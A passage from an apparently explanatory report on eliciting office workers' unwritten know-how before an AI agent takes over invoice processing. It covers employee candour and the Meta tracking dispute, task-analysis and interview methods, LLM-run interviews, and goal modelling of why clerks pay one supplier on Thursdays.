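Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 in the second. The difference is statistically significant, but it would have missed the usual 5% threshold with one fewer refusal in the AI group. The participants were paid volunteers in a simulation and could say no without consequences.

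Those who agreed were selective about what they released. In the AI group, 87% released their written decision and 87% released their reasoning, but only 65% released their conversations. The pattern was similar when the users were people. Participants explained that conversations were personal and easy to take out of context. This is a problem for someone preparing a handover, because staff use conversations to work out cases that don't fit the procedure.

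Five people in the AI group and one in the other group brought up being replaced. Participants rated what would make them more willing to share, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing. Being able to correct, restrict or withdraw their contribution averaged 6.03 in the AI group and 5.26 in the other, while receiving credit averaged 6.07 and 4.97. Both groups also wanted protection against being replaced. Not everyone wanted their name attached, so credit may have to be optional.

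The registered field trial *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is now testing credit with higher stakes among about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams at a large consulting firm. Employees can choose to train an AI agent on what they know. In half of the teams, those who do can receive recognition, better chances of promotion, and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The firm also tells a random half of employees that it may combine similar agents, which puts colleagues in competition, and tells the other half that it will not.

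The trial is due to end in July 2027, and its registration lists no results. Its main outcome is whether people sign up. The researchers also plan to look at how much time and data participants contribute, which is closer to a measure of candour but doesn't show what they left out.

### The dispute at Meta

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the company wanted to teach its models how people use computers, such as how they choose from dropdown menus. Meta, which was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, promised not to use the data to assess performance.

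When an employee asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was no way to do so on a company laptop. The software could record Gmail, and Bosworth advised people who were worried about this not to check personal email at work. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from using the software in Europe.

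By June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported on 22 June that Meta was suspending the programme. It was still suspended in September, and by then the petition had over 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

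Meta wanted general examples of computer use rather than one office's unwritten rules, and there is no public evidence that its employees worked differently while being recorded. But the dispute shows how quickly a promise about safeguards can fail, and an employer would struggle to get candid recordings from the same people afterwards.

### Terms that encourage candour

The surveys and Meta's experience suggest terms like these for a recording in the invoice firm:

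- The firm records only the programs that the invoice process uses, and names the few people who may see the result.
- Clerks can pause the recorder, and they see and correct their own recordings before anyone else does.
- They can later restrict how the firm uses a recording, or withdraw it.
- They receive credit for what they contribute, or stay anonymous if they prefer.
- The firm commits in writing not to use the recordings to judge their performance or to replace them.

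The last commitment must still hold after the handover, because in Cullen and colleagues' model people hold back in anticipation of the next round of bargaining. A firm that plans to cut the clerks' jobs cannot honestly make this commitment. It could instead pay for the knowledge or negotiate with the clerks as a group. If it does neither, it should expect less detailed recordings. The evidence for all these terms is mainly what people say would persuade them. None of the studies compared recordings made under different terms.

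### Signs that something is missing

The accounting system keeps records whether or not the screen recorder is on, so the firm can compare those records with the recordings. The firm's clerks split about 400 of the 10,000 invoices a year, or 4%, so a week's recording of 200 invoices should contain about eight splits. If splits come at random, the chance that the recording contains none is about 1 in 3,500, though it would be higher if splits bunch at the end of the month.

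If the week's recordings contain no split invoices, they are a poor guide to a normal week. The accounting system may still have the usual eight, in which case the clerks probably made them on another computer or while the recorder was paused. If the accounting system has none either, the clerks have stopped splitting invoices or put it off, perhaps to hide the practice, or perhaps just because they follow the written procedure more carefully when someone is watching.

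Other signs are a sudden drop in messages on the company's chat system, unusually slow work, and pauses that cluster around one supplier. All of these can have innocent explanations. A clerk may pause the recorder to open a payslip, and if a manager treats every pause as evidence of hiding something, clerks will soon be afraid to use the button. It is better to ask the clerk what the recording missed. Asking is also the only way to learn about some practices, such as phoning the warehouse on personal mobiles, because neither the accounting system nor the recorder captures those calls.

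## Interviewing and observing the people who do the work

To find out about the calls to the warehouse, someone has to ask the clerks or be in the room when a clerk makes one.

Staff sometimes withhold what they know on purpose. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes an AI system for sharing knowledge inside organisations, attributes most unshared know-how to three other causes: people don't know who would benefit from it, nobody prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to put it into words. An interview addresses all three, but it works less well for skills so practised that people no longer notice using them.

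### How much experts leave out

Researchers have measured these omissions mostly in surgeons, whose procedures are short enough to list step by step. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared three experts' filmed teaching of a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway, with a reference list of steps. To find out how much interviews added, the researchers also interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for bringing out the cues, judgements and decisions behind what a person does.

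Clark, Pugh and colleagues note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012) that experts in many fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. For a handover, this is worse than omitting actions, which an observer can at least see.

People who write about this research often say that experts leave out about 70% of the steps. Any such percentage depends on the researchers' list of steps. In a similar study of colonoscopy, the researchers made the list from interviews with the same three surgeons whose teaching they were checking. If a surgeon mentions 13 of 26 steps, the omission rate is 50%. If the researcher then splits each of the 13 unmentioned steps in two, the rate rises to 67%, although the surgeon has said the same amount.

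The researchers also worked from transcripts, which may have missed some of what the surgeons taught. A trainee can learn the angle of the blade by watching, even if the surgeon never mentions it, but an AI agent given only the transcript would not have that information. Experts probably leave out a lot, especially about decisions, but the surgeons' percentage can't be assumed to apply to invoice clerks.

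Some gaps exist because the interviewer spoke to the wrong people. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* describes interviews about a procedure in which surgeons inject cement into a vertebra. The surgeons described 21 sub-steps, the nurses 20 and the anaesthetists 22. The surgeons and nurses had 18 in common, but the surgeons and anaesthetists shared only 5, so interviewing only the surgeons would have missed 17 of the anaesthetists' sub-steps. In the invoice firm, an interviewer could miss the warehouse staff's and budget holders' steps in the same way.

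### Splitting the job into goals

John Annett and K. D. Duncan published hierarchical task analysis in 1967, originally for training operators in steel and petrochemical plants. The analyst begins with the goal of the job instead of a list of actions, because people reach the same goal by different routes when circumstances differ. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, gives seven steps:

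1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Get everyone with a stake in the task to agree on its goals, and on what evidence would show that someone had achieved them.
3. Choose the sources, such as interviews, observation, manuals and error records.
4. Split each goal into sub-goals and write a plan for each set.
5. Check the result with the same people, and return to step 4 until they find nothing wrong.
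6. Pick out the operations where failure matters most.
7. Propose a remedy for each and, if possible, test it.

Each operation has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows the person it has worked. A plan is the rule for the order of operations. It may be a fixed sequence, a choice ("if there is a spillage, clean the conveyor"), or a requirement to do two things at once.

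Here is part of an analysis for the invoice firm:

| Number | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pay valid invoices on time | Do 1 to 5 in order |
| 2 | Confirm that the firm ordered and received the goods | Do 2.1 and 2.2. If there is no delivery note, do 2.3. Then do 2.4 |
| 2.1 | Find the purchase order | |
| 2.2 | Find the delivery note | |
| 2.3 | Establish in some other way that the goods arrived | |
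| 2.4 | Compare quantities and prices | |

The written procedure has a single step here, "match". The analysis adds operation 2.3 because Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should, and to check that the sub-operations cover everything in the operation above them. An analyst who asks "what if there's no delivery note?" can see that a step is missing, but only a clerk can tell them that the step is a phone call.

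Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop splitting an operation when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost, p × c, is acceptably low. Suppose 300 invoices a year arrive without a delivery note, and an agent with no further instructions would mishandle one in ten of them at an average cost of $200. The expected loss is 300 × 0.1 × $200 = $6,000 a year, so operation 2.3 needs more detail. If the agent would fail to find the purchase order for one in 1,000 of the year's 10,000 invoices, at $20 each, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × $20 = $200, and the analyst can probably stop splitting operation 2.1.

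Both numbers are usually guesses, and p depends on who is doing the job. Annett points out that a novice needs far more detail than an experienced operator. An AI agent is a novice in only some parts of the job. It can compare two prices without any explanation, but it has to be told that the man on the loading bay knows what came in.

The method takes time and skill. Annett cites a trial in which nine engineering students learned 11 ways of evaluating a design, and this one took them the longest. In another, students who analysed painting a door or making a cup of tea mostly failed to construct an adequate hierarchy. Professionals also skip steps. In a survey of 30 task analyses from the defence industry, only half specified a stopping rule. Annett also concedes that analysts rarely report whether their remedies worked, and says the method's continued use is perhaps the best evidence for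 it. That evidence is weak, because people also keep using methods that only feel thorough.

A well-organized task hierarchy can still misidentify the cues that workers rely on. In one plant, even skilled operators were unsure how they reached an important decision. An experiment that blocked different sources of information showed that they were unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product. Analysts can also miss practices that look like ordinary steps. When clerks hold a supplier's invoices until Thursday, no input is missing and nothing fails, so the analyst has no reason to add a box to the hierarchy.

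### Going back over a real case

The critical decision method is suited to capturing the judgement used in a difficult case, which the hierarchy tends to miss. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders for the US Army. *Critical Decision Method*, on Klein's website, defines it as a retrospective interview about actual, non-routine events.

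The fire commanders seldom compared options side by side. They recognised the type of situation, and a suitable action came to mind. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander thought of the usual harness, realised it would not work, considered and rejected a second piece of equipment, then imagined using a ladder belt and went ahead. People who decide this way may have no rule to report. If an interviewer asks for one, they are likely to make one up, so it is better to ask about something they did.

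The interviewer goes over the same incident several times:

1. *Choose it.* Klein and MacGregor look for incidents from roughly the past three months in which a less experienced person might have failed. Mistakes are good material as well.
2. *Hear it.* The expert tells the story from beginning to end, with as few interruptions as possible.
3. *Build a timeline.* The interviewer goes back over the story, establishing what happened when and what the expert knew at each point. This usually exposes contradictions and brings back further details.
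4. *Mark the decision points.* These are the moments when someone could have acted differently, even if the expert never considered it.
5. *Probe them.* What did you notice? What were you trying to achieve? What else could you have done? What information did you want and not have? What would a less experienced person have done, and where would they have gone wrong?

The last question is probably the most valuable for a handover, because the firm is about to give the work to a newcomer. It also lets experts describe their skill without boasting. The interviewer should put these questions to the person who made the decision, as AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, an American health agency's guide to the parent method, advises. In the invoice firm that person is the clerk, although a manager may be easier to book.

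Interviews with paramedics produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis of a training video. Klein and MacGregor admit that cues were hardest to obtain for fast, automatic decisions and easier where people had time to deliberate. That is encouraging for office work. In their studies of data analysts and information-systems staff, they did not need to ask about sights and sounds and could concentrate on concepts and typical cases.

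A recording can help people recall decisions they make automatically. Blackhall and colleagues had ten experienced surgeons wear a recording device during colonoscopies, then used the recordings to help the surgeons recall their thinking. A recording of a clerk's screen could serve the same purpose.

The method's weakness is that it is built around memorable events, and no clerk would choose the Thursday invoices as a challenging incident. Memory is also unreliable. Klein and MacGregor's main assurance that the accounts are accurate is that the people they interviewed were nearly always pleased with the write-up, but people can be pleased with a flattering account. The invoice firm can do a little better by checking the clerk's timeline against the times in the event log.

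Each incident takes perhaps an hour or two of an experienced person's time, and the interviewer usually needs longer to write it up. A full programme takes many more people and much more time. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two surgical societies, recommends involving experts, typically more than 15, and allows three to six months for the cognitive task analysis alone.

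### Watching at the desk

Contextual inquiry is the most direct of these methods. Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt developed it for software designers who needed to understand their customers' work. The observer acts like an apprentice, sitting beside someone doing real work and asking about it as it happens.

The observer first picks a focus, such as everything that happens between receiving an invoice and matching it. The clerk then works normally, and at a natural pause the observer asks about something specific, such as "You wrote a number in the corner. What's that?" The observer also asks to see sticky notes, private spreadsheets and mail folders, which contain a surprising amount of procedure. Occasionally the observer offers an interpretation ("so you only check the price when the supplier is new?") and lets the clerk correct it. People who struggle to describe their work from scratch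 are often quick to spot errors in someone else's description. The observer writes up the notes the same day, while the abbreviations still make sense.

HPOG's *What is Task Analysis*, a fact sheet for the oil and gas industry, recommends a similar method called a walk-through/talk-through and uses hierarchical task analysis to organise the notes. The two work well together because a morning of observation produces pages of detail in no useful order.

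Observation can reveal habits that people consider too ordinary to mention, but it is a slow way to find rare ones. Suppose a clerk handles ten invoices a day and 3% of invoices lack a delivery note. An observer who spends half a day with the clerk sees five invoices and has a 14% chance of seeing one without a note. After a full week the chance is 78%, but for something that happens once in 1,000 invoices it is only 5%. To see more rare cases, the observer can take some from the event log and ask the clerk to handle them again. Clerks may also follow the written procedure more closely until they get used to the observer.

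| Method | Good at finding | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis | Conditions and branches absent from the procedure | A trained analyst, and several rounds of checking | Cues people can't name, and habits that look like ordinary steps |
| Critical decision method | Cues and judgements in difficult cases | An hour or two of an expert's time per incident, plus the write-up | Routine habits |
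| Contextual inquiry | Habits too ordinary to mention | Days of an observer's time | Rare and seasonal cases |

A firm that has only a week should probably start by spending two days with workers at their desks, then organise the notes as a hierarchy and spend the remaining time on the most unusual cases in the log.

### Questions that bring out the warehouse call

A good way to start the interview is with one real invoice that has an unexplained gap in the log. Asking "How do you match invoices?" would probably produce the written procedure. Asking "Do you ever phone the warehouse?" would get the answer immediately, but only an interviewer who already knew about the calls would think to ask it. The answers below are invented but plausible.

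| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can you take me through this invoice from when it arrived? | It came in on Monday. I matched it, it got approved, and we paid it that Friday. |
| You opened it at 9:10 and matched it at 11:40. What happened in between? | Oh, there was no delivery note. I had to check we'd got the goods. |
| How did you check? | I rang the warehouse. |
| Who do you speak to, and what do they tell you? | Whoever's on the loading bay. They go and count the boxes. |
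| What answer would not have been good enough? | "Should be here somewhere." And if it's over $5,000, I want it in an email. |
| What if nobody had picked up? | I'd have left it till the next day. I wouldn't pay it. |
| What would someone new have done? | Sent it to the head of accounts, like it says. It would sit there for a week, and then the supplier would ring me. |
| When did you last have no delivery note and not ring the warehouse? | With the cleaning contractor. There's nothing to deliver, so I ask the office manager. |

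The first answer is honest but leaves out the call, and an interviewer who accepted it would have missed it. Asking about the time gap brings out the missing note, and the next few questions establish what counts as proof. Finally, the interviewer asks for a counterexample and learns of an exception that nobody was looking for. All invoices for services may need different treatment.

The interviewer should then visit the loading bay. The clerk may not know whether the warehouse staff count every box or glance at the shelf and say yes because the clerk sounds busy.

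### From training people to instructing agents

The best evidence that these interviews are worth the trouble comes from research on training. A meta-analysis compared instruction based on cognitive task analysis with instruction based on other sources, and found an average benefit of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the first group would do better than about 81% of the second. The meta-analysis covered fairly few studies, and the benefit varied a lot with the method and the setting.

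The benefit should probably carry over to agents. Better interviews help trainees by recovering information that the instructions would otherwise lack, and an agent without it will fail for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues gave coding agents notes that helped in this way, though the notes came from practice on the code instead of interviews.

The benefit may be larger or smaller for an agent than for a human trainee. Part of what helps a human beginner is general knowledge that a capable agent already has, so recovering it would add little. But a trainee who gets poor instructions can watch a colleague, overhear a phone call or ask at lunch. An agent has only the sources the firm has connected it to, so it may depend more on whatever is specific to the firm. The training studies don't show which difference is larger, so the 0.871 figure can't be used to forecast how many invoice errors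 an interview will prevent.

A firm can measure the benefit by rerunning old invoices, as with the splitting rule, once with the interview findings in the specification and once without them.

### What expert-system builders learned

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to transfer experts' knowledge to machines by building expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. Getting the rules out of experts took so long that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck.

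Klein and MacGregor, writing near the end of that boom, give several reasons for the difficulty. The most capable people were often too busy to take part, so organisations offered junior staff instead. Some excellent practitioners disliked talking about their work. Managers identified experts by rank or years of service, which do not always reflect skill. Experts were also reluctant to contradict one another, which is a good reason to interview the firm's clerks separately before bringing them together.

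The program's format also caused trouble. Interviewers often asked for knowledge in the form the software needed, so experts whose skill was mainly recognising situations had to express it as rules. In one project, Klein and MacGregor gave a sponsor short case studies of how data analysts worked. Once the sponsor understood the expertise involved, it abandoned the expert system it had been considering, at a lower cost than Phoenix.

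The builders usually dealt with this by working in rounds. They interviewed the expert, built a prototype, looked for gaps and contradictions, and went back with more questions. This is worth copying, because seeing a wrong answer on the screen helps experts recall details they would leave out if they started from a blank page. For example, a clerk who never mentioned the cleaning contractor will mention it after seeing a draft agent ask the warehouse to confirm that the cleaning was delivered.

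Language models have removed much of the need to turn people's knowledge into rules. An agent can use a clerk's story about a difficult invoice as it stands, including the parts that don't fit a rule, but someone still has to get the story from the clerk.

### Interviews by language models

A language model could do some of this interviewing, and it is cheap enough to question every clerk instead of three. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated companies and reported 94.9% "full-knowledge recall", though that figure is easy to misread.

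The researchers had an interviewing agent reconstruct the description of a data table by talking to simulated employees. They varied the size of the company, the depth of its hierarchy, the number of informal connections, how easily and how far knowledge spread, and the number of columns in the table. They ran each of the 288 combinations three times, for 864 simulations. In each company, one employee knew everything about the table at the start, and pieces of that knowledge spread to colleagues much as an infection would.

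The agent began with a random employee at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it updated its description, gave the description a score out of 10, listed the gaps, and decided whether to continue or move on. If an employee recommended a colleague, the agent moved that colleague to the top of its interview list.

The 94.9% figure means only that the final description mentioned every column in the table in 820 of the 864 runs. The agent didn't have to explain the columns correctly to get credit, and according to the paper, it knew the table's name and columns before the first conversation. A language model acting as judge gave the column descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent rated its own descriptions 7.43 out of 10 on average, and 6.75 once it could compare them with the originals.

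The simulated employees also made the interviewer's job easier than it would be in a real office. They ran on GPT-4o mini, the same model as the interviewer, and their prompts already put the relevant facts into words, whereas the clerk in the example above had forgotten that there was anything to tell. Unlike real employees, they also had no other work to do and no risk of losing their jobs.

The list of columns may have helped most. An interviewer who has all the column names can tell which ones still need an explanation. The invoice firm has no list of its exceptions, so its interviewer can't tell which ones are missing. A newer model would hold a better conversation than GPT-4o mini, but it would have the same problem.

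The simulation is more informative about whom to ask. In companies of 200, the agent reached the one fully informed employee in only 14% of runs. Across all the simulations, reaching that person made almost no difference to how faithful the description was (a correlation of −0.06). Following recommendations from colleague to colleague was usually enough, at least where knowledge had spread. Informal contacts also reduced the number of conversations the agent held, from an average of about 36 in companies without any to about 15 in the best-connected ones. But if only one clerk knows why a practice exists, the interviewer still has to reach that clerk.

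Zuin and colleagues have since begun using the agent with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work. They report early results indicating better documentation but give no figures. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes a system for the energy industry that would combine structured interviews with recordings of experts thinking aloud as they solve problems. In a convincing trial, a model and a skilled human interviewer would each question staff about the same process, and researchers would compare both sets of findings with the event log and several days of observation.

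Another approach skips the interview, so it doesn't rely on people to explain themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) has a model learn from experts' decisions and put the underlying knowledge into words. This is more promising for splitting invoices than for the warehouse call, which the records don't contain.

Until there is better evidence, a sensible use for a model is to run the first round of interviews, asking every clerk about a few odd invoices from the log. A person can then follow up on the answers that don't make sense.

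### When to stop interviewing

Researchers commonly stop at saturation, the point where further interviews add nothing new. To judge when that happens, the interviewer lists after each session any new exceptions that would change the agent specification. A reasonable rule is to stop after three sessions in a row that add none, provided the sessions have covered every role in the process. With only four clerks, a second session with the same person counts if it deals with different invoices.

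Suppose ten sessions add 8, 5, 3, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 exceptions. The firm stops after the tenth with a list of 21. If it had stopped after the sixth session, the first to add none, it would have missed one exception.

Stopping after three sessions in a row with nothing new is a compromise. If the next session still had a 50% chance of producing something new, three empty sessions in a row would happen only one time in eight. If the chance were 20%, they would happen about half the time. The rule therefore makes it unlikely that the firm will stop far too early, but it could easily stop slightly too early. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 25%, the firm would need 11 empty sessions in a row. That is hard to justify for most office processes, but it may be worthwhile where a single missed exception could cost more than the interviews.

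This arithmetic assumes that the sessions are independent, but clerks who learned the job from the same colleague will have the same blind spots. The last three sessions should therefore differ from one another. One could be an observation at the end of the month, and another a session with someone in the warehouse.

The analyst can also check the interviews against the event log. Before the first interview, the analyst picks ten kinds of exception that appear in the log and doesn't tell the interviewer which ones. If the clerks mention seven of the ten without prompting, the interviews are finding about 70% of the kinds that appear in the log. If the interviews have produced a list of 21 kinds, the estimated total is about 21 / 0.7 = 30, with nine still missing. Ten is a small sample, so the true total could be quite different. It is also likely to be higher than 30, because clerks probably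 remember exceptions recorded in the system more easily than ones they settled over the phone.

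## Working out what each practice is for

The same steps can serve several goals, so knowing what the clerks do is not enough to give an AI agent its objective. An agent can copy the steps without knowing the goal behind them as long as nothing changes, but in a new case the possible goals may call for different actions.

### Three reasons to wait until Thursday

Suppose the supplier whose invoices the clerks hold sends its bill every Monday. On Wednesday it sends a credit note for goods the firm has returned. The firm's largest customer also pays on Wednesdays. The clerks pay the supplier on Thursday, which could have at least three explanations:

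- *Cash flow.* They wait for the customer's money so that the firm doesn't overdraw its account.
- *The credit note.* They wait so that they can deduct it from the bill.
- *Habit.* The firm used to print its cheques on Thursdays. It stopped years ago, and nobody changed the payment day.

Now the supplier moves its billing day to Wednesday. The credit note still follows two working days later, so it arrives on Friday.

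| Purpose of waiting | What the agent should do now |
|---|---|
| Protect cash flow | Pay on Thursday, because the customer still pays on Wednesday |
| Deduct the credit note | Wait until Friday |
| None | Follow the firm's ordinary payment schedule |

An agent told to "pay this supplier on Thursdays" would pay the day after the bill arrived, before the credit note came. If the credit was worth $200, the firm would overpay by that amount. The firm could deduct it from the next bill, but only if someone noticed.

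Even the step itself is ambiguous. The old records fit both "wait three days" and "wait until Thursday", but an agent following the first rule would now pay on a Saturday.

### Asking why and how

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve. One of its methods, KAOS, models goals and the links between them. Van Lamsweerde (2001), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, explains that a step-by-step account of one run of a process leaves its purpose implicit. The analyst finds the purpose by asking "why?" about each step, and finds what a goal requires by asking "how?". Documents and interview transcripts are a good place to start, since phrases such as "in order to" often introduce a goal.

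Asking why a rule exists can also expose a missing rule. Van Lamsweerde gives an example from the control system for San Francisco's BART trains. One rule was that trains must not enter a closed gate. Analysts asked why, and found that the purpose was to keep trains off a track switch that is in the wrong position. This works only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, so they needed a second rule requiring that.

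A goal can need all of its subgoals, or it can have alternative ways of being met. Here is a small model for the Thursday invoices. The top goal is to settle this supplier's bills properly, which needs all three of these:

1. *Pay only what the firm owes after credits.* The clerks can wait for the credit note, or pay in full and deduct the credit from the next bill.
2. *Keep the bank balance above its minimum.* They can pay after the customer does, or the firm can arrange an overdraft.
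3. *Pay by the due date.*

"Pay on Thursday" could belong under the first goal, the second, both or neither. *Why Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* adds "how else?" to the analyst's questions. That question is especially useful here because an AI agent may have options that the clerks didn't, such as checking for the credit note every hour.

The model also gives the analyst a way to check a proposed instruction. In van Lamsweerde's notation, the check is:

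R, As, D ⊨ g

The requirements on the software (R), the assumptions about everyone else (As) and the facts of the domain (D) must together guarantee the goal (g), and they must not contradict one another. For the first goal:

- *Requirement:* the agent pays on Thursday and deducts any credit note it has received.
- *Assumption:* the supplier bills on Monday and sends a correct credit note two working days later.
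- *Fact:* nobody can deduct a credit note before it arrives.

These guarantee that the firm pays only what it owes. If the billing day moves from Monday to Wednesday, they no longer do. The requirement "pay after the credit note arrives" would work for any billing day. This illustrates van Lamsweerde's point that goals are usually more stable than the ways of achieving them.

A requirement that does not help meet any goal may be unnecessary. The Thursday rule would seem to have no purpose if it were only a habit or if the analyst had overlooked a goal. Finding no purpose is therefore a reason to look again, and whether to keep the practice is a separate decision.

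Clerks may invent a reason for a practice, so it helps to describe a change and ask what they would do. For example, an interviewer might ask, "If the supplier billed on Wednesdays, when would you pay?" A clerk who answers "after the credit note" has probably identified the practice's goal.

Van Lamsweerde mentions industrial projects whose participants found such models worthwhile. That is weaker evidence than a comparison with other methods, but a model this small takes about an hour to draw, so it doesn't have to save the firm much to be worth having.

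### Whose goal it is

A goal model can make it seem as if the firm had a single set of purposes. Yu (1997), in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering*, instead starts from the people involved and what they need from one another. Yu's method, called i* (pronounced "i-star"), distinguishes four kinds of dependency:

| One party depends on another for | Example in the invoice firm |
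|---|---|
| A goal, achieved however the other party likes | The treasurer depends on the clerks to keep the account out of overdraft |
| A task, done in a particular way | The auditor depends on the clerks to file each credit note with its bill |
| A resource | The clerks depend on the supplier for the credit note |
| A "softgoal", with no clear point at which it is met | The purchasing department depends on the clerks to keep the supplier happy |

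Yu illustrates the method with software for scheduling meetings. The software takes over collecting people's available dates and finding one that suits them. But the organiser still depends on important participants to turn up, and still has to get their assurance that they will.

An analyst preparing a handover should make the same distinction. The agent can take over the payment, but the supplier may also depend on a particular clerk to phone when the money will be late. Studying the payment steps wouldn't reveal this, and the calls will stop if the firm moves the clerk to other work.

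### Looking for obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) point out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. One of their examples is a scientific journal that wants every review back within four weeks. But a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, the request may get lost, or the author's file may not open.

They call such a condition an obstacle. It must be possible, and it must prevent the goal from being achieved. If O is the obstacle, G the goal and Dom what the analyst knows about the domain, the two conditions are:

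- Dom ⊭ ¬O (nothing known about the domain rules the obstacle out)
- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (if the obstacle occurs, the goal fails)

To look for obstacles, the analyst supposes that a goal has failed and asks what could have caused it. Suppose the firm has paid more than it owes. One possible cause is that the credit note never came. The firm could respond in several ways:

- *Weaken the goal.* Deduct the credit only if the note arrives before the due date.
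- *Prevent the obstacle.* Ask the supplier to put credits on the bill itself.
- *Give the job to someone else.* Have the warehouse supply the value of returned goods, so that the firm doesn't need the supplier's note.
- *Repair the damage.* Deduct the overpayment from the next bill.

Only some obstacles deserve this much attention. *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* (van Lamsweerde, 2012) recommends estimating how likely each one is and how severe its consequences would be. The probability that an obstacle occurs differs from the probability that it does harm. For example, an ambulance's GPS can fail without the ambulance getting lost. Similarly, the credit note may often be late, but this costs the firm little if the supplier always carries the credit forward.

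Obstacle analysis can uncover cases that have never happened, so it usefully supplements the event log and the interviews. But it depends on identifying the goal correctly. An analyst who believes the clerks are protecting cash flow will look for late customer payments and may never think about credit notes.

### From the folder to the purpose

In the 1970s and 1980s Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, studied how technicians and plant operators find faults. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. The level above any item gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the means. If the clerks are waiting for the credit note, the hierarchy might look like this:

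| Level | In the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay suppliers what the firm owes them |
| Quantities to keep in balance | The money paid equals the value of the goods kept |
| General function | Settle the supplier's account |
| Process | Compare the bill, the returns and the credit note |
| Physical form | The "Thursday" folder, the documents and the payment screen |

A list of steps is most likely to lack the second level. Suppose one week the supplier replaces the returned goods instead of giving credit. No credit note will come, so an agent waiting for one would hold the payment until somebody intervened. An agent that knows about the balance can work out that the firm has kept goods worth the full bill and should pay it.

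Rasmussen developed the hierarchy for physical equipment, where laws such as the conservation of energy determine what has to balance. In an office, the equivalent rules are partly conventions, so two analysts may draw different hierarchies for the same work. Analysts should show their hierarchy to the clerks before relying on it.

### What comparisons can add

The firm can also compare cases where the clerks followed a practice with cases where they didn't. Suppose the log contains 104 weekly bills from the supplier. The clerks paid 98 on Thursdays and later had to correct an overpayment on one. They paid the other six earlier and had to correct overpayments on four.

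This suggests that waiting prevents overpayments. But six is a small number, and a temporary clerk who was also making other mistakes may have paid all six. The evidence also doesn't prove that the clerks wait in order to prevent overpayments, because a habit can have a useful effect that nobody intended.

Weeks in which the three explanations predict different payment days are more informative. If the credit note came on Friday, a clerk waiting for it would have paid on Friday. If the customer paid on Monday, a clerk only protecting cash flow could have paid on Tuesday. If the clerks paid on Thursday in both weeks, habit becomes more likely. But a clerk following an old instruction without knowing the reason for it would also have paid on Thursday, and that reason might still be good.

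### Causes in an event log

The arrows in a process-mining graph show the order of steps, but are easy to mistake for causes. *The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that accepts a loan, then emails the customer and archives the file. Acceptance triggers both later steps, but archiving takes longer, so the email is always finished first. Process-mining software may therefore draw an arrow from the email to the archive, and a manager might wrongly conclude that sending the email faster would speed up archiving.

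The researchers looked for causes by applying an algorithm called LiNGAM to the times of the steps. For two steps, A and B, it assumes a straight-line relationship:

time of B = β × time of A + an independent error

The algorithm fits a line that predicts B from A and another that predicts A from B. The errors are unrelated to the predictor in the true causal direction, but in the wrong direction they usually are related, provided the times don't follow a bell curve. The algorithm can therefore choose a direction without an experiment.

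Fournier and colleagues' method recovered the correct structure from artificial logs, but they had generated those logs to fit its assumptions. They then applied it to a university's payment requests that an administrator had rejected and staff had resubmitted. In 241 cases, the request needed new approval from the administrator and a supervisor, and only the supervisor's timing appeared to affect the final request for payment. Another 136 cases also needed a budget owner's approval, and in those the administrator's timing appeared to matter too. Someone investigating delays might therefore be wrong to look only at the supervisor.

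That finding depends on how the researchers measured time. The administrator's separate influence appeared when they counted from the start of each case, but disappeared when they counted from the preceding step. The method also assumes that the log contains every common cause, and the invoice firm's log doesn't meet this assumption because it omits customer payments. If the credit note had arrived every Wednesday without exception, no algorithm could determine whether the clerks were responding to it or to the calendar.

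Even a correct causal analysis would not show what the clerks intend. If it established that the arrival of the credit note causes the payment, the clerks could still be waiting to deduct the credit, or just using the supplier's Wednesday email as a reminder to pay.

### Why behaviour does not determine the goal
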